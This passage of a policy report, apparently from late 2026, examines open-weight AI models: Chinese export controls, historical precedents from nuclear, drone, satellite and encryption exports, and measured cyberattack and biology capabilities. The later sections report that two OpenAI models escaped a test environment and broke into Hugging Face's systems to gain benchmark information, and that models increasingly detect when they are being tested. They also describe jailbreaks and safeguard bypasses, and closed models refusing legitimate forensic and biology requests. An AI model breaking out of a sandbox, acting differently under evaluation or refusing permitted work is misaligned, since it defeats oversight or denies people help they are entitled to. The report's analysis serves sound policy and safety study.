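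However, government pressure may leave no public record. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, says that in July Chinese officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. By early December, Alibaba had withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, ByteDance's flagships were still closed and Zhipu hadn't yet posted GLM-5.4. Commercial motives can explain all three companies' decisions without any official pressure, although the pattern looks suspicious. ByteDance had always kept its flagships closed, and both Alibaba and Zhipu published flagships in August, after the report of the talks. Moonshot also published K3.1 Pro under the same national rules.

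### What Beijing gains from open models

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks some observers overlooked this second part when they concluded that China had committed itself to open-weight releases. Chinese law on generative AI gives equal emphasis to development and security, and Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them. The October notice has the same two aims. The ministry's spokesperson gave security as the first reason for the AI controls and support for open source as the second.

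Free models win foreign users for Chinese companies and put pressure on the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. They also support Xi's diplomacy, since the ministry promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes. If China banned releases, it would lose much of these benefits while American closed models were still ahead.

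The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so. The threat is real for a foreign start-up that has built its product around the next Kimi or DeepSeek model. It is weaker than a threat to cut off oil or chips, because the start-up can keep using the version it has. How much pressure Beijing could apply depends on how quickly that version becomes obsolete, which may take less than a year at the current pace.

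### Will Beijing restrict models at the frontier?

China may start restricting releases if its developers take the lead. American laboratories now learn little from most of what Chinese developers publish, but publishing a model better than every closed one would give away an economic and military advantage. According to the Reuters story, models such as Anthropic's Mythos have also made Beijing worry about AI-driven cyberattacks, which would give it another reason to keep China's best model in the country.

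The October draft contains some evidence that Beijing treats technologies this way. In solar power, where Chinese companies lead the world, the government proposed banning exports of production technology for perovskite cells, an advanced type of panel. A solar executive told Global Times that the approach was to open mature technologies fully while protecting advanced ones. In AI, where China is mostly behind, the draft offers automatic licences for open releases. This resembles the challenger hypothesis applied to a country that shares technology where it trails and restricts it where it leads. The comparison is rough because solar manufacturers rarely give away their production methods, and the government had no custom of open release to preserve.

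Several Chinese experts expect or support different rules for different models. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, described the draft to Global Times as a tiered system that prohibits exports of "core" large models and restricts exports of "important" ones. Cheung and Wang also see signs of tiered governance for open-weight models. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, so the controls could continue to cover frontier models while older ones become unrestricted.

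The Chinese government could tighten the system without a new law by keeping the list as proposed and ending automatic licences for open releases above a certain rank or level of hacking ability. That seems more likely than a general ban, because it would protect the most sensitive models and keep most of the benefits of openness. The wording of the automatic licence in the final list will therefore be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than speeches in favour of open source.

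Even a complete halt to open releases in China wouldn't end them elsewhere. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so open models might at first fall about three months further behind closed ones. The gap could then grow, because American and European developers learn from the models and research that Chinese companies publish. These developers would also face less competition from free models, so they would have more revenue to protect by keeping their own models closed.

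## How did rival suppliers spread dangerous technologies in the past?

The United States led the world in nuclear technology, armed drones, satellite photography and encryption, and it restricted exports of all four. Each time, suppliers in other countries offered something similar. These cases test whether challengers spread dangerous technologies that a leader withholds, although most of the challengers sold the technology instead of giving it away.

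### Competition to sell reactors

In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and a 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain and Canada, its wartime partners. But Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could build reactors themselves and were willing to sell. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that competition among such suppliers makes it easier for countries to get the bomb.

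A buyer with several possible suppliers can make them compete. It can form five groups of four bidders from five suppliers, and 210 from ten. Suppliers that fear losing the sale cut their prices, offer reactors that produce more plutonium (which can fuel a bomb), and ask fewer questions about the buyer's plans. Great powers can prevent this by making suppliers follow common rules. In Gheorghe's theory, this is easiest when one power dominates the world and hardest when several powers are bitter rivals.

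India used this competition skilfully. France signed a nuclear agreement with it in 1951, and American officials worried that other suppliers would take the market and ignore the risk of weapons. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered civilian nuclear help to countries that gave up the bomb, and the United States relaxed its 1946 law the following year. Britain gave India the design for its first reactor in 1955. Canada then supplied a larger reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's programme, visited Moscow while the Americans were preparing another offer, and Indian officials made sure the Americans heard about the Soviet terms. An American firm also helped design India's reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

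In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from the Canadian reactor. This was the harm American officials had feared, and American exports meant to prevent it had contributed to it.

To look for a wider pattern, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants that reprocess spent fuel or enrich uranium, the two ways to make bomb material. Ten countries had built nuclear weapons by 2014. Seven built them while suppliers competed freely, up to 1974. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, and one did so after 1990.

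Ten countries are too few to settle the question, and the first of them, the United States, had no market to buy from. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks treaties are a simpler explanation for the decline. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which technology was unsafe to share. All these explanations predict fewer new nuclear states after 1974, so the totals can't distinguish between them.

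### Why France helped Israel

Competition explains how buyers got good terms, but not why a state would help another build a bomb. France gave Israel sensitive nuclear help from 1959 to 1965, and Israel probably had a weapon by 1967. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) compiled data on such transfers and found no evidence that states make them for money. The supplier's strategic position predicted them better.

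Kroenig set out the reasoning in a 2010 talk with the same title. A state that could invade another loses that option if the other gets the bomb, so powerful states have the most to lose when nuclear weapons spread. A weaker state loses little, and it gains if the new weapon constrains a stronger rival. He therefore expected sensitive nuclear help to come from states that couldn't invade the recipient, that shared an enemy with it, and that didn't rely on a superpower for protection. He expected superpowers to be the least willing to help anyone.

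Gheorghe and Kroenig can both be partly right, because Kroenig studies only the most sensitive transfers, while Gheorghe also counts ordinary reactors, which suppliers were clearly eager to sell. In the late 1960s, Canada prepared such a generous offer for Romania that the head of Canada's state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" India's reprocessing plant doesn't fit Kroenig's argument well, because a superpower's industry contributed to it.

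In both Kroenig's argument and the challenger hypothesis, the weaker party spreads a technology and the stronger one withholds it. In Kroenig's argument, however, the weaker party benefits by constraining a rival rather than by selling more. His argument applies less well to model weights, because a government that encourages its companies to publish weights also equips its own opponents, whereas France could help Israel without helping Israel's enemies. A state that reasons as Kroenig describes should therefore prefer private transfers to open release.

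### Seven suppliers agree on limits

After India's test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger invited the main nuclear suppliers to secret talks. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) describes how seven countries, including the Soviet Union, founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France, which had refused to sign the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, was the hardest to persuade, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. Kissinger persuaded France by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus. In 1975 the members agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and to require international inspections for a list of other exports.

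South Korea soon felt the effect. It had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and wanted reactors from Canada. According to Gheorghe, France agreed to cancel the sale in return for compensation, Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary compares South Korea with three other disputes of the 1970s and finds that American pressure had a mixed record, partly because conditions in the buying country often mattered more than diplomacy.

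The agreement also had large gaps. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues that the group didn't work properly until the 1990s. France wouldn't insist that buyers open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, and the group held no meetings between 1978 and 1991. As early as 1976, British officials had information that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. Without a forum to coordinate in, suppliers took several years to restrict even some of it. Pakistan built a bomb, and Iran and North Korea later obtained Pakistani enrichment technology. The members tightened their rules only after Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991.

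The group therefore probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but a determined buyer needed only one supplier outside it.

### Armed drones from China

The United States began firing missiles from drones in 2001 but sold very few armed drones abroad. This was largely because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement meant to limit missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category also covers drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres and a payload of at least 500 kilograms, according to DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020). The agreement isn't legally binding, and Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* notes that neither China nor Israel belonged to it.

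China became the main alternative supplier of armed drones. According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Eighteen more countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019. Eleven of those countries bought from China, while the United States exported them to only one country. Horowitz and colleagues note that China maintains the models it exports fall just below the strictest category of an agreement it had never joined. China could therefore claim to respect the agreement.

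In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) used yearly data on countries from 1994 to 2019 to study what made a country likely to seek or obtain armed drones. Threats such as terrorism and the type of government both mattered. Until 2010, democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to pursue armed drones, after allowing for other differences. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them. The researchers attribute this change to China's entry into the market.

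The timing fits, but around 2011 several Arab countries also fell into civil war, and a decade of American strikes had shown governments what drones could do. The purchases are more direct evidence. Binder (2021), in *The Drone Dealer*, reports that China sold drones to close American partners such as Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. For these countries, the American limits mostly changed which country supplied the drones.

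By 2017 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was arguing that the limits hadn't significantly slowed the spread of drones. It also complained in *Proliferated Drones* that the limits reduced US influence over how other countries used drones. The Trump administration relaxed the rules in 2018 and went further in 2020. Horowitz and Schwartz describe the 2018 change as modest in *A New U.S. Policy Makes It (Somewhat) Easier to Export Drones*. Chinese sales were a central argument for both changes, so competition from China probably did cause the United States to loosen its limits, but only after about seven years.

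Some of the harm people feared from drone exports did occur. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) predicted that drones would matter little in wars between states, because air defences can shoot them down, but that governments would use them against terrorists and domestic opponents. Nigeria, Iraq and Turkey did use them that way. But the paper underestimated the role of drones in wars between states. In 2020 Turkish drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. Turkey had become another exporter, so a Chinese ban would no longer have stopped the trade.

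### Sharper pictures from space

American spy satellites took the best pictures in the world, but the government kept those pictures secret. Its civilian Landsat satellites produced images with pixels about 30 metres wide. In 1986 France launched the SPOT satellite and began selling images with 10-metre pixels to customers around the world. Moscow then began selling pictures from its own military satellites, at 5 metres and later at 2, which is sharp enough to make out large vehicles and aircraft. Defence officials worried that hostile states and terrorists would buy such images.

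American companies wanted to compete, and the end of the Cold War had left defence contractors short of work. A 1992 law made private satellites easier to license. In March 1994, the White House issued Presidential Decision Directive 23, which instructed officials to look favourably on any satellite if comparable images were already available, or planned, on the world market. It named SPOT as an example. This case has more direct evidence than any other that a challenger's offer led a leader to loosen its limits, because the government made foreign supply the test for granting a licence.

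The United States then overtook its rivals. The American satellite Ikonos began supplying 1-metre images for public sale in September 1999, according to NOAA, which licenses these satellites. In the early 2000s, only American commercial satellites took pictures that sharp, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Within a decade, the United States had gone from holding back its technology to being the most open supplier. The companies earned less than they had hoped, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* describes the industry as growing but less successful than its early supporters had imagined.

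The government gave up less control than it seemed to. The directive let it order a company to stop taking or selling pictures during a crisis. When American forces attacked Afghanistan in 2001, it instead bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's pictures of the country for about two months. It also kept tight limits on exports of the satellites themselves. A 1999 law treated nearly all of them as weapons, on the assumption that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead if it was strict enough. Aerospace Corporation notes that many people doubted that assumption within a couple of years.

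It is harder to tell whether the feared harm followed. Indian investigators reported that the gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 had studied Google Earth, which shows commercial satellite images. But an accomplice had also visited the targets and filmed them, so the images probably added little risk.

### Encryption that anyone could write

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a weapon, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. From late 1996 companies could export 56-bit products, but only if they also planned products that let others recover the key.

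Foreign companies faced looser rules. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, searched the web, trade magazines and mailing lists for encryption products made outside the United States. They found 805 from 35 countries, up from 656 in the survey's December 1997 version. At least 167 used strong encryption with longer keys than American companies could normally export. Some makers advertised that American products came with red tape and weak protection.

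The survey had biases. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that opposed the controls, helped pay for it. It also counted products instead of sales, so it showed that buyers had alternatives but not how many chose them. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated the world market and that some foreign products were weaker than their makers claimed. However, a presidential advisory group reported that the German company Brokat had won half the European market for internet banking software after starting out by offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers did.

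Free software was harder still to control. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and people were soon using copies of it abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. The challenger was a single person inside the leading country, and nobody had to apply for a licence to get the program.

In September 1999 the U.S. government agreed to loosen its limits on encryption exports. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) says companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. The rules took effect in January 2000. They also let companies sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments, according to the U.S. Department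 of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

Foreign products were one of several reasons the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says only that its 1999 survey "arguably" led to the change. Congress was also considering bills to relax the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how programmers had challenged the controls in court as limits on free speech.

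Schwartz (2000) reported in *U.S. Eases Encryption Export Rules* that police and intelligence officials had warned that strong encryption would cripple their ability to track criminals and terrorists. The harm was real but much smaller than the officials had feared. Criminals do use strong encryption, and police still find phones and messages they can't read, but investigators can often use other evidence, such as location records. The same encryption also protects bank payments and private conversations from criminals.

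### Did rivals make the leader give way?

The table sets the four cases side by side. The United States was the leader in all of them.

| Technology | What the United States withheld | Who else supplied it | Time from rival supply to relaxation | What ended or saved the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Nearly all nuclear technology, from 1946 | Britain, Canada, France, Norway, Sweden | About 3 years (1951–54) | The US began exporting too; suppliers agreed new limits in 1975 |
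| Armed drones | Most sales of armed drones | China, later Turkey | About 7 years (2011–18) | The US eased its rules in steps |
| Satellite images | Pictures as sharp as rivals were selling | France, the Soviet Union and then Russia | About 8 years (1986–94) | The US licensed what rivals already offered |
| Encryption | Keys above 40 bits, later 56 | Companies in 35 countries, and free software | Nearly 7 years or more (by 1993 to 2000) | The US dropped most limits for private buyers |

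In every case, rivals were supplying the technology before the American government relaxed its restrictions, and the records suggest that this was a major cause. But the government usually took most of a decade to respond, which is slow compared with AI, where open-weight models typically match closed ones within a year.

The United States was the leader in all four cases, so they may reflect American politics more than how leaders behave in general. All four are also cases in which rivals appeared, so they leave out technologies like the F-22 stealth fighter. Congress has banned exports of the F-22 since the 1990s, and no foreign competitor has led it to lift the ban.

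Pressure to relax export controls also came from American makers of satellites, drones and software, who wanted to sell products abroad that the law kept them from selling. Every sale by a foreign rival gave them an argument for relaxing the controls. This pressure is mostly missing in AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI can already sell access to most of their models abroad without publishing the weights. They may lose customers to a strong Chinese open-weight model, but that doesn't give them the same reason to demand permission to release their own weights.

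### How weights differ

Unlike drones or reactors, model weights cost almost nothing to copy. China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over a decade, and each one had to be built. Amazon's Ergo fits on a single hard drive, and a thousand people can download it as easily as ten. A supplier of drones or reactors also chooses its customers, so a government can press it to refuse a particular buyer. Governments can't do this with a developer that publishes weights, because the developer doesn't choose who downloads them.

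Using model weights requires little tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and can't easily write down. Nuclear exporters trained foreign engineers for years, and the buyers still struggled. South Korean scientists enriched uranium in a laboratory, but realised that they couldn't make enough there for a bomb. Most of what a model has learned is in the weights file, and a user with ordinary technical skills can run it with free software. Acting on the model's answers may still take a lot of skill, particularly in biology.

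Suppliers of the older technologies also kept some control after the sale, unlike a developer that publishes model weights. In 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a reactor on condition that Romania return the used fuel, from which it could otherwise have extracted plutonium. A drone supplier can withhold spare parts, and a satellite company can stop selling new pictures.

The computers needed to run the largest models are the main exception. A government could try to control the chips, as nuclear suppliers restricted enrichment plants more tightly than reactors. Chips would be harder to control, because thousands of companies rent them out for ordinary work, while an enrichment plant is large and has few uses. Chip controls would be more likely to limit how many copies of a model an attacker can run than to stop the attacker from running one.

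### The closest precedent

Of the past cases, encryption is the most similar to model weights. Both are software that anyone can copy across a border in minutes, and both have far more legitimate users than criminal ones. A free release of either by one person or company can defeat a rule that every other supplier obeys. Encryption also shows that a leading country gains little from restricting its own companies once comparable foreign products are available.

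Comparing model weights with encryption could make weights look safer than they are, because encryption mainly hides information, whereas a model may help someone attack a computer network. The modest harm from encryption is therefore weak evidence that the harm from weights will also be modest.

The encryption example could also make controls look more hopeless than they are. A few good programmers can write an encryption program from a published description, and Hoffman and colleagues found 512 companies outside the United States that made or distributed such products. Only a dozen or so developers can train a model near the frontier. Before a release, weights are therefore more like enrichment technology, which so few countries could supply that seven of them could agree on useful limits. The Soviet Union and the United States kept up that cooperation through the rest of the Cold War,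 so rivalry between China and the United States wouldn't necessarily rule out something similar.

But such an agreement would have to be much stricter than the nuclear one. When Pakistan's enrichment technology spread, it reached a handful of countries, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group could still hold back the rest. If one capable AI developer stayed outside an agreement and published its weights, anyone with enough computing power could use them. The other developers' restraint would have delayed such a release only until the outsider caught up.

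## What dangerous capabilities do open weights already have?

By late 2026, people could download a model that can break into an up-to-date web browser, and several that answer sensitive questions about biology. How much danger these models add depends on what people could already do without them.

### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposed a way to assess this added danger, or marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) breaks the assessment into six steps. The assessor first specifies a threat, such as criminals using a model to find software flaws, then works out what risks and defences would exist without open models. The assessor next estimates how much risk the release adds and how hard that risk would be to defend against, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues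 reviewed research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons in 2024, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

The danger added by releasing a model's weights has to be measured against models that people can already download. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% in July 2026. GLM-5.2, which was already available, scored 24%, so publishing K3 added 8 points on that test, not 32. The best closed models scored higher than K3, but comparing it only with them would wrongly suggest that its release added nothing, because closed developers can watch for attackers and cut them off.

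*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't make these comparisons systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model. Testing before release is also getting harder, as models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### Breaking into Firefox

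Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) is the clearest public demonstration of a dangerous open-weight model. In its tests, GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using security fixes that the browser's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. Opening a malicious web page in one of those versions could have exposed the files on a user's computer, even if they clicked on nothing. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

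The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, or about $17,000 per version. That may be closer to what a newcomer would pay for the first few attacks. Both figures are small for a criminal group, since Firefox has about 200 million users.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on those too. They think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it after the researchers reported it, which should make such attacks harder. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page and use the stolen data without getting caught.

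Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when their safeguards were turned off. GLM-5.3 therefore gave the ability to build exploits to people whom Anthropic would have turned away.

A full estimate of marginal risk would also require running the same test on older open-weight models and on human experts using ordinary tools. There is some evidence about the older models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 to be more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

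### Other tests of cyberattack

In 2025, the main worry about Chinese open-weight models was how readily they complied with harmful requests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But DeepSeek's models were clearly worse at cyber tasks than the best American ones, which made their compliance less useful to an attacker.

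By mid-2026, open-weight models could do much more. UK AISI has built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable closed models. K3 was weaker at building exploits, and never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average.

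GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap with closed models in August. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's broader cyber index.

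Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI found that neither model could complete its hardest network.

These networks are easier to attack than many real ones. The Last Ones has a route deliberately built into it, no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests are therefore better evidence about attacks on small, badly defended organisations than about attacks on a bank. Attacks on badly defended organisations are still a serious problem, because many schools, clinics and small companies fit that description.

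### The cost of running a large model

A server with eight of Nvidia's largest processors could hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, but would cost several hundred thousand dollars. Even Moonshot ran short of computers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* estimates that hardware to run a smaller model, a light version of GLM, costs between $5,000 and $15,000, though such a model may not be capable of the attacks that the full one can carry out.

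But attackers don't have to own the hardware. Ament and colleagues used hosted copies of GLM-5.3 and presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider refused or blocked them. Long attacks can also be cheap. In July 2026, AISI put the price of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though DeepSeek has since raised its prices.

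Hardware limits how many attacks a group can run, and how secretly, more than whether it can attack at all. Hosting companies can look for suspicious customers, but a group that can afford its own server avoids that scrutiny.

### Few known attacks

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. But Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Zhipu posted its weights. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

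A month without reported attacks using the model weakens predictions of immediate disaster, but it is poor evidence that attackers aren't using the model. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company at first didn't know which model was behind them, even though it had records of more than 17,000 of their actions. A month is also a short time for a criminal group to adopt a new tool, and for investigators to find out what happened and publish it.

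*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argued that the absence of catastrophic misuse shouldn't reassure anyone while models are improving so quickly. This is a reasonable warning about future models, but applying it to every release would make the lack of attacks irrelevant, however long it lasted.

### Biological knowledge

There is less evidence about biology, and most of it concerns what models know or are willing to answer.

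Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describes how they retrained the larger, 117-billion-parameter version to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and cyberattacks. For the biology tasks, they also let it search the web. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

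The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The study fits the idea of marginal risk unusually well because it compared what a determined user could get from the model with what was already available. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and open-weight models have improved greatly since then.

The public evidence is weaker for newer Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer counted the same as a useful one. GLM-5.2 does have substantial scientific knowledge, scoring 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, against 95.5% for GPT-5.5.

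A comparison with GPT-5 gives more reason for concern. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with extra biological safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice cause severe harm. CAISI later judged DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5 overall, and anyone can download V4 Pro and run it without the monitoring that OpenAI relies on. V4 Pro may still be worse at biology, since a model's abilities can be very uneven.

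Knowing what to do is only part of biological work. People also have to obtain materials, keep cells alive, notice contamination and work out why an experiment failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain that too.

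The trial suggests that the closed models of mid-2025, which open-weight models have since matched on many general tests, didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might gain more from a model than a beginner with no practical skills.

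### Which restrictions last

People who have a model's weights can undo its refusal training by accident as well as on purpose. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes.

A short delay before release doesn't solve this. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In tests published in September, Fasano and colleagues bypassed those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. That model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

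Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text about biological threats filtered out. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The effect of filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the protections from earlier methods, which typically failed within a few dozen steps.

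The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than Kimi K3. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from the ordinary biology it had learned, so the result may not fully apply to models of that size.

Some developers of specialised biological models also filter their training data. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, published Evo 2 in 2025. Its developers trained it on DNA from a vast range of organisms but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so it performed poorly on those viruses. EvolutionaryScale had made a similar choice a year earlier for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. A later study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that a determined user could restore some of Evo 2's missing ability, though the altered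 model did only slightly better than guessing on one test of a worrying use.

Filtering training data is probably less suitable for preventing cyberattacks. People who repair software need to understand many of the same flaws as people who attack it, so removing all the relevant material would make a model worse at programming. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before posting the weights, yet the model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The removal may have weakened particular skills, but the model could evidently still carry out long attacks.

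### Help for defenders

The attack on Hugging Face also shows why defenders want open weights. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). The leading closed models refused to help the company reconstruct the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

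The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. 华卫 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* that AI agents cut several days of analysis to a few hours. Running the model privately also kept the passwords and attack code in the records inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

GLM-5.2 helped investigate the Hugging Face breach after the company's security team had contained the attack, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, gives the model too much credit by describing it as containing the attack.

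Biologists have the same trouble with refusals. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused a legitimate question about a method for preparing patients' samples. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both answered, and a molecular biologist gave their best answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The same person wrote and graded the only question, so the result is weak evidence about which model is best. But when a safeguard blocks ordinary research, some of the people it blocks will switch to a model without one.

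Defenders can also use powerful closed models, if the developer lets them. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 software flaws with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Open weights make this kind of help available to organisations that no developer has chosen as a partner. But finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, while GLM-5.3 took less than two days to attack Firefox. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

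## When will the next dangerous capabilities be openly available?

Defenders can prepare better for a downloadable hacking model if they know roughly when to expect it. A forecaster can estimate the release date by adding the capability lag and the publication delay to the date a closed model first shows the ability. The forecaster also needs to estimate the probability that at least one developer with a good enough model will publish it.

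### One willing developer is enough

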